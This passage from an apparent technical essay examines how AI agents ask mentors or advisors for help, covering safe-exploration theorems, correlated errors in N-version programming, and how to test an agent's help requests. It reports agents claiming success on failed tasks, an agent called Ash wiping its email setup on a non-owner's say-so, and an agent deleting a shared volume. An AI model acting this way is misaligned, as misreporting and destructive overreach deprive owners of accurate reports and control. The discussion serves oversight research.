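The help rule makes this worse because it sends the mentor the decisions in which every plan looks potentially ruinous. A mentor's error is likely to do the most harm in those decisions, and the theorem covers none of them.

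Cohen and Hutter also derive a corollary titled "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". As β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action the mentor would never take. This rules out a great deal if the mentor is a careful surgeon, but it doesn't rule out unchecked deletion if the mentor sometimes deletes volumes without checking.

In these designs the mentor takes the action, whereas in many products the second AI reviews an action that the agent proposes, as OpenAI's approval reviewer does. Discussing systems in which a supervisor watches and steps in, Cohen and Hutter warn that "a mentor may not recognize action sequences which lead to critical failure", even if the same mentor would never stumble into them. Cohen and colleagues make the same point in the paper on curiosity. A mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence only because it is complicated and unfamiliar. That protects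 a system in which the mentor acts, but not one in which a capable agent works out the sequence and asks the mentor to approve it, so none of the guarantees above carries over to an approval step.

### Copying a demonstrator cautiously

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a related agent that imitates a demonstrator instead of pursuing a reward. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose it has two plausible models of the demonstrator, one giving "edit" 0.9 and "delete" 0.1, and the other giving them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the lower figure for each action, so it edits with probability 0.6, deletes with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. Its requests quickly become rare. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting all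 along, the paper also gives an upper limit on how likely it is with the imitator.

Developers commonly train a language model for reward while penalising it for straying from a base model that predicts human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail, because an ordinary predictor never quite rules out simple behaviour that no person would show. In an experiment, a model playing a teacher earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone, and it learned to send mostly empty messages. The paper's proposed fix, which works in theory, is to use the cautious imitator as the base model. With high probability, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so it never does anything the demonstrator never does.

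The imitator asks for help when its models disagree about what the demonstrator would do. If the demonstrator plainly would delete the volume, the models agree and the imitator deletes it without asking. Nobody had a practical version when the paper appeared. The obvious approximation is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose disagreement triggers the request. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Models with similar training may all miss the same possibility.

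*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* continues this work with an agent that believes a very large loss is possible, although real rewards never go below zero. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might bring the loss, and a simple override gives control to a mentor whenever the agent's predicted value drops below a threshold. The agent's regret against its best mentor grows more slowly than time, and its optimising policy never triggers a bad event of low complexity before a mentor has triggered it. Adding a mentor can therefore only raise the standard for performance, but if that mentor triggers a bad event, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent triggering it too.

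### Survival as a product

Plaut and colleagues use a setup without world-models. At each step the agent sees an input describing its situation, then chooses an action or asks the mentor. The payoff is the probability of getting through that step without catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The probability of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs, so even small risks at each step greatly reduce it over a long run. An agent that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.37. To survive 1,000 steps with probability 0.99, it must be safe with probability about 0.99999 at each step.

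The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life we learn whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers, so unlike the pessimistic agent, it can't discover from poor rewards that an answer was wrong.

To apply an answer to a new case, the agent needs some link between cases. The assumption that provides this link is called local generalization. Suppose the agent takes the mentor's answer for one input and uses it for another. Compared with the mentor's own choice for the second input, this changes the chance of survival by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, where L is a fixed number. With L = 1 and inputs 0.01 apart, borrowing the answer changes the chance of survival by at most 0.01. The 2025 paper gives the example of X-rays showing a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If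 the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description of the cases has to place them far apart.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, if an algorithm's help requests become a vanishing share of its steps, then in the general problem its worst-case regret approaches 1, the maximum. In their proof, they divide the range of inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. An answer about one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section it hasn't asked about.

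These small risks compound over the run. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong guess lowers the chance of surviving that step by 0.000025 on average. An agent that makes far fewer than 10,000 requests guesses wrong about half the time, so its chance of surviving the run is about four in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive.

### Asking because the case is unfamiliar

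The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, where mistakes are cheap. (One version also needs inputs that are not too concentrated on a few cases.) The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues then works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight on each of a finite set of candidate policies, and proposes an action by drawing one of them according to the weights.
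2. On a random share of steps it asks the mentor, and lowers the weights of the candidates that disagree with the answer.
3. On the other steps it looks up earlier cases in which it asked because the input was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the action it is now proposing. If the nearest is farther away than a threshold, it asks.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Neither kind of request depends on how sure the agent is, so the agent may ask for help even when it is confidently wrong. This is an advantage over a help rule based on confidence. The PocketOS agent would have had to ask before deleting the volume, however certain it was, if it had no similar case on record in which the mentor chose deletion.

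The rule works only as well as its measure of distance. The theory requires the agent to measure distances exactly, which the 2025 paper compares to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has. If a designer computes distance from the agent's internal representation of its situation, the blind spot can return. An agent that represents "a staging volume" the same way whether or not the live system shares it will measure the dangerous case as very close to the safe ones and won't ask for help.

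A wrong answer also affects nearby cases, because once the mentor has wrongly answered "delete", the agent records that answer and deletes in every nearby case where it proposes to, without asking again. If the mentor would have made the same mistake in those cases, the agent does no worse than the mentor. But the mentor's behaviour may change abruptly at the edge of a blind spot, and the agent can then apply the wrong answer to cases the mentor would have got right. This breaks the local generalization assumption unless L is enormous, and since the regret bound grows with L, an enormous L makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

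The algorithm also needs many answers. Ignoring constants, a run of a million steps takes about 100,000 requests if a single number describes each input, and the regret bound is about 0.01. With ten numbers per input, it takes about 720,000 requests and the bound is about 0.5. The 2025 paper reduces the number of requests to roughly half a million, which it acknowledges is barely sublinear. The cost of asking a person this often is a strong reason to use an AI instead, unlike in Kosoy's finite setting, so the quality of the AI's answers matters even more.

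### Regret measured against the advisor

Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's probability of surviving the run minus the agent's. If the mentor survives with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.97, regret is 0.02. If both survive with probability 0.6, regret is zero, even though this agent is far more likely to end in disaster than the first.

Under their theorem, regret goes to zero as the run gets longer, no matter how safe the mentor is. With an AI mentor, the theorem guarantees an agent nearly as safe as that AI would be if it did the job alone. Anyone who uses the result as a safety argument must establish the mentor's own probability of survival separately.

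Plaut and colleagues accept this, noting that low regret becomes trivial if the mentor's chance of survival falls to zero. They think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest it may be better to avoid an application where no such mentor exists. They add that their bounds can show how quickly an agent becomes unsafe if its mentor will eventually fail, which could help in planning a short deployment.

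The 2025 paper extends the result from surviving to earning reward in a world where actions have lasting effects. The agent has a single run without resets, and the number of states may be infinite. Regret compares the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start, which removes the weakness in Cohen and Hutter's comparison. If the mentor's first action leads to a state with full reward forever and the agent's leads to one with none, the agent's regret is nearly the length of the run, however sensibly it behaves afterwards.

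The proof shows that if an algorithm avoids catastrophe well enough for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, it must also earn nearly as much as the mentor. Both its regret and the number of requests it makes to the mentor grow more slowly than the length of the run. The average payoff gap per step therefore shrinks to zero, although the total gap may not.

Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's level of performance, because the authors dropped the condition that the mentor takes only safe actions. They are also interested in agents that learn cautiously without a mentor, since one may not always be available. One idea is for the agent to learn from bad but survivable experiences, as a person who has had food poisoning is more careful afterwards.

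### What a shared blind spot breaks

| Result | What prompts a help request | What a shared blind spot breaks on the advisor's side |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | The hypotheses disagree about whether the advisor might take the action | The condition that the advisor never enters a trap, so the theorem no longer applies |
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor might do much better, or every plan might be ruinous | The added premise that the mentor won't cause the event; the theorem still holds but exempts the mentor's steps |
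| Cohen and colleagues (the imitator) | The models of the demonstrator disagree | The added premise that the demonstrator never does the harmful thing; the theorem still holds |
| Plaut and colleagues, including the 2025 extension | The case is far from earlier ones with the same action, or a random draw | Inside the blind spot, only the hope that the mentor is safe; at an abrupt edge, local generalization as well |

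The agent's half of the blind spot keeps it from asking the advisor at all, as when all of Kosoy's hypotheses share a false belief. The pessimistic agent is less prone to this failure because it only needs to keep μ_E in its set, but a practical version with a few hand-picked or learned world-models could easily leave μ_E out. In the online-learning setting, the equivalent failure occurs when the distance measure makes a dangerous case look familiar. The random requests will still catch some of these errors if the mentor knows better.

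For someone judging an AI advisor, the most misleading results are those that hold even when the mentor is bad. An AI that fails wherever the agent fails can meet every formal condition in Cohen and Hutter's theorem. Its vendor could truthfully say that the theorem applies, and the agent could still cause a disaster by copying the advisor, because the theorem does not cover the advisor's own actions.

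## Calculating how much error an advisor removes

An operator can use a short calculation to find how many errors a particular fallible advisor will remove, if we know how likely the agent and the advisor are to be wrong in the same cases. None of the guarantees above provides this number.

### The gain from deferral

Suppose an agent faces many decisions. In case x, the agent is wrong with probability a(x) and its advisor with probability b(x). A case includes everything the help rule can depend on, such as the agent's draft answer, so a(x) is higher if the draft looks odd.

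Without an advisor, the expected number of errors is the sum of a(x) over all the cases. With deferral, it is the sum of a(x) over the cases the agent keeps, plus the sum of b(x) over the cases it hands over. If we subtract this total from the earlier one, the kept cases cancel out:

gain = sum of [a(x) − b(x)] over the cases where the agent asks

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count the system's errors in the same way, as the model's mistakes on the cases it decides plus the expert's mistakes on the cases it defers.

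The advisor's overall accuracy does not appear in the formula. Overall accuracy is an average over every case, including those the agent will never ask about, and an advisor may be much less accurate on the cases the agent finds doubtful. If a(x) and b(x) are equal in every case, every term is zero and no help rule can produce a gain. This is true even if the two systems make different mistakes, as long as they are equally likely to be wrong in each case.

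The gain also can't exceed the sum of a(x) over the cases where the agent asks. The agent doesn't ask when it is confidently wrong, so even a perfect advisor can't remove those errors.

### Three advisors with the same accuracy

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and would get 500 of them wrong without help. It asks for help on 200 of those 500 but not on the other 300. It also asks on 800 decisions that it would have got right. This is quite a good rule for when to ask, since the agent is wrong 20 percent of the time when it asks and only about 3 percent of the time when it doesn't.

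Now give this agent one of three advisors, each of which is wrong on 500 of the 10,000 decisions, or 5 percent:

- One makes errors that are independent of the agent's, so it is wrong on 5 percent of any group of cases.
- Another shares 60 percent of the agent's errors. It is therefore wrong on 120 of the 200 errors that the agent asks about. Its remaining 200 errors fall among the 9,500 decisions that the agent gets right, which is about 2 percent of them, or 16 of the 800.
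- The last makes exactly the same errors as the agent.

| Advisor | Wrong among the 200 | Wrong among the 800 | Errors the agent never asks about | Residual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Independent errors | 10 | 40 | 300 | 350 |
| Shares 60% of the agent's errors | 120 | 16 | 300 | 436 |
| Identical errors | 200 | 0 | 300 | 500 |

The independent advisor corrects 190 wrong decisions and spoils 40 right ones, for a net reduction of 150 errors. The advisor that shares 60 percent of the agent's errors corrects 80 and spoils 16, for a net reduction of 64, or about 13 percent of the agent's total. The identical advisor removes none, although all three would get the same score on a benchmark.

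An advisor with a much better score can still remove fewer errors. If an advisor is wrong on only 100 of the 10,000 decisions, but all 100 are among the 200 errors that the agent asks about, it leaves 400 errors. The independent advisor leaves fewer, although it makes five times as many mistakes.

A better rule for when to ask for help would remove many errors with some of these advisors and none with others. If the agent asked about only its 500 errors, the independent advisor would leave 25 errors, the advisor with 60 percent overlap would leave 300, and the identical advisor would leave all 500. If the agent asked about all 10,000 decisions, each advisor would leave 500 errors, because the agent would be replacing its own 5 percent error rate with the advisor's, which is also 5 percent.

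It helps to split the advisor's error rate into its rate when the agent is right and its rate when the agent is wrong. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) uses this kind of split to estimate the errors of several experts against a reference expert. In one example, the reference fails 20 percent of the time. The other expert is wrong 10 percent of the time when the reference succeeds and 60 percent of the time when the reference fails. Its overall error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The calculation doesn't assume that the two experts' errors are independent.

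If we treat the reference as an agent and the other expert as its advisor, the agent gains nothing by deferring, because in every 100 cases the advisor corrects 8 errors and spoils 8 good decisions. Someone who saw only the corrections would think the advisor was working well.

The formula so far counts all errors equally, but an operator usually cares most about a few. Multiplying each term by the harm an error would do in that case gives more weight to the harmful ones. Suppose ten of the agent's 500 errors would destroy data, and the agent is confident in nine of those cases. Then the advisor can prevent at most one of the ten, however many small errors it corrects.

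### Asking only where the advisor is better

Since each term in the sum is a(x) − b(x), the agent should ask only where the term is positive. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this rule minimises errors. Under it, the model defers exactly where the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's own best answer. If asking carries a penalty, the advisor's advantage must also exceed that penalty.

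This differs from asking whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose the agent is 70 percent sure how to repair a failing test and 70 percent sure which systems use a storage volume. Its advisor is right 95 percent of the time about tests and 60 percent of the time about volumes. A fixed threshold treats the two questions alike, but the better rule sends this advisor only the question about the test. For the question about the volume, the agent needs a different advisor or a safe default, because it shouldn't simply trust its own 70 percent either.

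To follow this rule, the agent needs to estimate b(x) from records of the advisor's answers in cases where the right answer is known. Such records can go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to about 72 percent in the late morning. An AI advisor's error rates can also change when the provider updates the model. The paper also notes that a deployed system can observe whether the expert was correct only on the cases it defers, so it gets no new evidence about the rest.

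The advisor may also know something the agent doesn't. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert with information that the model never sees, as when privacy rules keep part of a patient's record from it. Then b(x) can be low even where a(x) is high for any model that lacks the information. So a second copy of the agent's model might be useful if it could look up which systems use the volume, while a more capable model might not be if it saw only the agent's transcript.

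An agent can also be trained to suit its advisor. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, a simple classifier can't fit two groups of cases at once, and the expert handles the larger group perfectly. The classifier does badly on both groups if it is trained alone, but if it is trained together with its rule for asking for help, it learns the smaller group and defers to the expert on the larger one. Training the agent on the advisor's outputs could instead give it the advisor's weaknesses.

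The gain formula assumes that the system uses the advisor's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that learn to correct the answer first. For example, a weather model that always forecasts too high may be useless until the system subtracts the bias. So an inaccurate advisor can help if its errors are predictable and differ from the agent's. An advisor that always returns the agent's own answer gives the system nothing to correct.

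### Comparing every decision

Suppose the system uses comparison instead, on all 10,000 decisions, and a third party settles every disagreement correctly. Then only joint errors can survive.

| Advisor | Errors that can remain | Disagreements to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 500 |
| Independent errors | 25 | 950 |
| Shares 60% of the agent's errors | 300 | 400 |
| Identical errors | 500 | 0 |

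The remaining errors are upper limits, because two wrong answers may differ, in which case the question still goes to the third party. They equal the errors left under deferral with the perfect help rule.

With the independent advisor, someone has to settle 950 disagreements, and the agent was right in half of them. If nobody is available and the system stops whenever the two disagree, it blocks 475 bad actions and 475 good ones. The identical advisor never disagrees with the agent, so an operator who judged advisors by how rarely they interrupted the work would choose it, even though it adds no protection.

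Real third parties make mistakes too. If they settle one disagreement in ten wrongly, the independent advisor leaves up to 120 errors and the advisor with 60 percent overlap leaves up to 340. Settling disagreements more carefully can't remove the errors that the agent and advisor share, because those never reach the third party.

### Why separate work produces the same mistakes

Multiplying the agent's error rate by the advisor's gives the rate at which both are wrong only if their errors are independent. If each is wrong 5 percent of the time, for example, both would then be wrong 0.25 percent of the time. Software engineers examined the assumption of independent errors in the 1980s, when they studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system takes the majority's output.

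Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the versions would generally not fail independently even if the teams never spoke to each other. They gave each input a value, which later writers called its difficulty: the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on that input. For a single input with difficulty θ, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ². Averaged over all the inputs that the system might receive, this becomes:

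probability that both fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Multiplying the error rates gives the squared mean. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Since some inputs are nearly always harder than others, the programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

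Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time, and under another 60 percent. If we pick one condition at random and toss both coins under it, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of 25, even though the coins don't influence each other.

The effect can be much larger than one percentage point. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through a made-up program with five possible inputs, one of which is easy and accounts for 99 percent of use. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58 percent of the time. Multiplying that rate by itself gives about a 0.003 percent chance that two versions both fail, but the true figure is 0.37 percent. So when one version fails, the other also fails nearly two times in three.

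Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect for a majority vote, using a distribution of input difficulty that they thought realistic. On nearly 99 percent of inputs no program failed, and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A vote among five versions reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, while the independence assumption predicted a reduction of more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the five predicted under independence.

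Their model describes teams that all work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The variance then gives way to a covariance:

probability that both fail = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

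This suits an agent and an advisor that are different models. The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. With the advisor that shares 60 percent of the agent's errors, both are wrong together 3 percent of the time. Multiplying the error rates gives 0.25 percentage points of that, and the covariance adds the other 2.75.

Two systems whose errors have a negative covariance can do better than two independent ones. Suppose the agent is wrong on 10 percent of the cases in one half and never wrong in the other half, while the advisor has the opposite pattern. Each is then wrong 5 percent of the time, and they are never wrong on the same case.

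Littlewood and colleagues knew of a negative correlation only in a rather contrived experiment, and they saw no way to justify assuming one in a real application. They concluded that designers must measure the dependence between two versions. They also showed that the same equation holds for one particular pair of programs, so an operator can apply it to a specific agent and advisor without knowing about the wider population of models. They cautioned that a partner with very different weaknesses can be a worse choice than a similar one if it is much less reliable overall.

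### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar points, check them against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

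Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes were errors of reasoning. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined occurred in programs from both universities. The student with the most experience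 of real-time programming, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

Knight and Leveson had tested only one problem, and they concluded that N-version programming could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it didn't work. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three voting programs in the experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some of the single programs.

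Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the exercise with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the same specification and obtained 48 acceptable programs from a range of tools and models. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the groups never failed.

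The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. The worst single program had failed 10,469 times. So voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program, but nearly every group that failed still got much the same few hundred inputs wrong. The most common mistake was using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them.

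### What a second run of the same model can catch

A good objection is that a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so a second run may avoid a mistake the first run made. If so, even an identical model is worth consulting.

That depends on the kind of error. A slip occurs on some runs of a case and not on others, while a systematic error occurs on every run. Most errors lie between these extremes, and the model's probability of error on each case is what matters. This probability is Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty, applied to the runs of one model.

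Suppose a model is wrong 5 percent of the time overall, and the system compares two runs on each of 10,000 decisions. The number of errors that the comparison catches depends on how that 5 percent is spread over the cases:

| Where the errors fall | Variance | Both runs wrong | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.05 in every case | 0 | 25 | 95% |
| Probability 0.5 in a tenth of cases | 0.0225 | 250 | 50% |
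| Probability 1 in a twentieth of cases | 0.0475 | 500 | None |

In every row, the first run makes 500 errors on average. The figures for the middle and bottom rows assume that two wrong runs give the same wrong answer. When they give different wrong answers, comparing them catches more errors.

Deferring to a second run helps less than comparing the two runs. Both come from the same model, so before either has started they are equally likely to be wrong. If the agent decides whether to ask from the task alone, deferring therefore gains nothing, even when every error is a slip. It helps only if the agent can see that something is wrong with its first draft, because the draft is then more likely to be wrong than a fresh attempt.

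Evidence from ordinary software supports the objection. Two copies of a program have the same faults, but they don't always fail together. Littlewood and colleagues report that in Tandem computers, which ran two copies slightly out of step, the second copy survived 82 percent of the failures caused by software, because many of those failures depended on a temporary state of the machine. In another experiment, which reused programs from the 1986 study, researchers retried failed inputs with small changes. Depending on the fault, the retry failed anywhere from 0 to 99 percent of the time. Retrying therefore worked well for some faults and rarely for others, and nothing about the retry itself showed which kind of fault was present.

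*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much majority voting among programs reduces errors. Voting among programs from the same model achieved about a quarter of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44 percent for programs from different models.

More runs help only up to a point. Under a majority vote, extra runs make the outcome worse in any case where the model is wrong more than half the time. With an error probability of 0.6, the majority is wrong 65 percent of the time with three runs and 68 percent with five. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect with programs. Requiring all the runs to agree is safer, but when an error is close to systematic, adding runs reduces the risk slowly. Suppose a model assumes on 90 percent of runs that a staging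 volume serves only staging. Five runs will all agree to delete the volume 59 percent of the time.

Littlewood and colleagues thought that estimating the difficulty of a particular input would probably be impractical, because it would take a great many separately written programs. An operator can easily do it for a language model by running the model a hundred times on the same case. If the answers vary, some of them are slips that a second run could catch. If all hundred agree, the model may be reliably right or systematically wrong, and the operator can only find out by checking the answer against a source other than the model.

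## Testing whether the agent asks for help where it is wrong

An advisor can't remove more errors than the agent asks about. That limit depends on the agent and its rule for asking for help, so an operator can measure it before choosing an advisor.

### What to record

The test needs decisions whose right answers someone can establish without relying on the agent or the advisor. Old logs and copies of live systems are good places to find them. The set should include plenty of actions that nobody can undo, such as deletions, payments and messages to customers. The operator then does the following:

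1. Run the agent on these decisions in a sandbox, with the same prompt, tools and means of asking for help that it will have in production.
2. Whenever the agent asks, record what it was about to do and whom it asked, and reply only that no advice is available and it should use its own judgment.
3. Let the agent finish, and mark its decision right or wrong.
4. Put the decision in one of four groups: wrong and asked, wrong and silent, right and asked, or right and silent.

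The reply in step 2 is empty because real advice could change the agent's decision and hide whether it would have been wrong. The prompt can also produce requests by itself. In one experiment in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), the prompt told the agent that reviews were a normal part of the work and that it should use at least one. An agent that asks for help under that prompt may not ask under a different one.

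A request for help should count only if it could have prevented the error. It has to come before the action, concern that action and reach someone able to judge it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that fails this standard. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, chat and command-line access on isolated machines. One researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, asked the researcher, who was not its owner, to confirm, and wiped its local email setup. The owner had to reinstall the setup by hand, and the message was still on the provider's server.

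A log of this incident would show that Ash checked before taking a destructive step. But Ash checked with the person who wanted the deletion, not with the owner, who bore the loss. Shapira and colleagues conclude that their agents could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to the owner. They also noticed that the same agents readily asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to work autonomously. Their case studies show that such failures happen but don't measure how often, so an operator needs to count them.

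### Why the overall request rate misleads

Two rates summarise the test. The request rate on errors is the share of the agent's wrong decisions on which it asked. The needless request rate is the share of its right decisions on which it asked. Here are made-up counts for two agents that make the same number of errors:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All requests | 400 (40%) | 80 (8%) |
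| Request rate on errors | 12 of 60 (20%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Request rate on reversible errors | 11 of 50 (22%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Request rate on irreversible errors | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Needless request rate | 388 of 940 (41%) | 38 of 940 (4%) |

Agent A asks for help five times as often as the other agent, which makes it look more cautious, but its requests fall disproportionately on decisions it gets right. If it had asked at random on 40 percent of its decisions, it would have asked for help on about 24 of its errors on average, twice as many as it did. A quick check on any agent is to compare its request rate on errors with its overall request rate. If the two are about equal, the help rule does no better than chance.

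The irreversible errors need a separate line because an average over all errors mostly reflects the small ones. They are also the hardest to measure. If an agent asks for help on one of ten errors, its true rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. Agent B asked on six of ten, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. With 100 errors, the range around 60 percent narrows to about 50 to 70. An agent that gets one irreversible decision in a hundred wrong would need to make 10,000 of them to produce that many errors, so the operator has to seek out hard cases. These can come from past incidents or from a test system with a deliberate trap, such as a staging volume that the live service also uses. The operator should measure the rate of needless requests on ordinary work, because an agent will reasonably ask more often on hard cases.

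### What a confident error does to each help rule

| Help rule | What triggers a request | What happens in a confident error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The agent reports a confidence below a threshold | It reports high confidence, so there is no request |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Several runs on the same case give different answers | The rule catches slips but misses errors that every run repeats |
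| The agent's own choice | The agent calls the advisor as a tool | It doesn't call |
| Distance from known cases | The case is unlike those on record | The rule can still trigger a request, unless the case looks familiar |
| Separate controller | Another program reacts to events such as error messages or the end of the task | The rule can still trigger a request, if the events occur |

Rules that rely on the agent's stated confidence or its own choice to ask for help fail when the agent is confidently wrong, because both depend on the agent's doubt. These rules are also the easiest to use. According to Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, repeated sampling multiplies the computation at every step, while trained detectors need labelled data and sometimes access to a model's internals. Commercial providers often withhold the probabilities that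 a model assigns to its own words. That leaves asking the model how sure it is, and Matsnev lists overconfidence as the main weakness of this method.

Matsnev has the agent report two numbers, one for its confidence in the action and another for whether the user's request is complete. The agent asks when the second number indicates that details are missing. On a set of household tasks, this improved a combined score for asking at the right times by 73 percent over a single confidence number, averaged across five models. However, the score judges whether the agent was right to ask by whether the task left out information, which half the tasks did by design. If an agent misunderstands a complete task and does the wrong thing without asking, the score counts its silence as correct. A vendor's figure for "asks when appropriate" may measure the same thing, which is useful but doesn't show whether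 the agent asks when it is wrong.

### What agents do when the choice is theirs

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer. The agent combined three copies of the model Qwen3.7-plus: one judged whether the task was possible, one planned it and one carried it out. Its average score was 82.9, against a human reference of 72.4. It failed 71 tasks and ended 64 of them by claiming success. Of the other seven, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one. The model that carried out the tasks had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

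Kumar and colleagues then ran a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same tasks. It solved only 113 of them but declared failure 142 times. They take this as a sign that greater capability removed the tendency to report trouble. The two agents differ in size, design and training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The weaker agent's reports were also unreliable, since it falsely claimed success 118 times. Still, the result shows that a more capable agent isn't necessarily better at reporting when it is stuck.

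Declaring failure is not quite a help request, since nobody was there to answer, but both require the agent to act on a sign of trouble. The stronger agent seems to have failed at this step. Its written reasoning contained phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" in 83 percent of its failures and 45 percent of its successes, though part of the gap arises because failed runs were longer. In one run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible and then reported it done. These would be confident errors if help came only when the agent asked for it, but a rule based on its written reasoning might catch some of them.

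Tests of factual knowledge show a similar tendency to answer regardless. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include refusals and partial answers. In October 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, but a lower overall score than Gemini 4 Carbon because it gave more wrong answers.

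The rates can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92 to 51 percent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those two figures come from an older version of the test and aren't comparable with the October ones, because the new version drops questions that had become too easy. A low rate isn't enough by itself, since a model that refused every question would score zero. An agent with tools can also look things up, which these models may not have been able to do. For someone choosing an agent, the figures are a reason to run the test above on the particular model, because a model that knows more can also guess more.

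### Alarms outside the agent

Kumar and colleagues also built an alarm that monitors the agent from outside. It learns what successful runs look like, including how long steps take, how much text the agent writes and how the screen changes. During a new run, it adds up the deviations and goes off when the total crosses a threshold. This is close to a distance rule, and it doesn't rely on the agent to report a problem.

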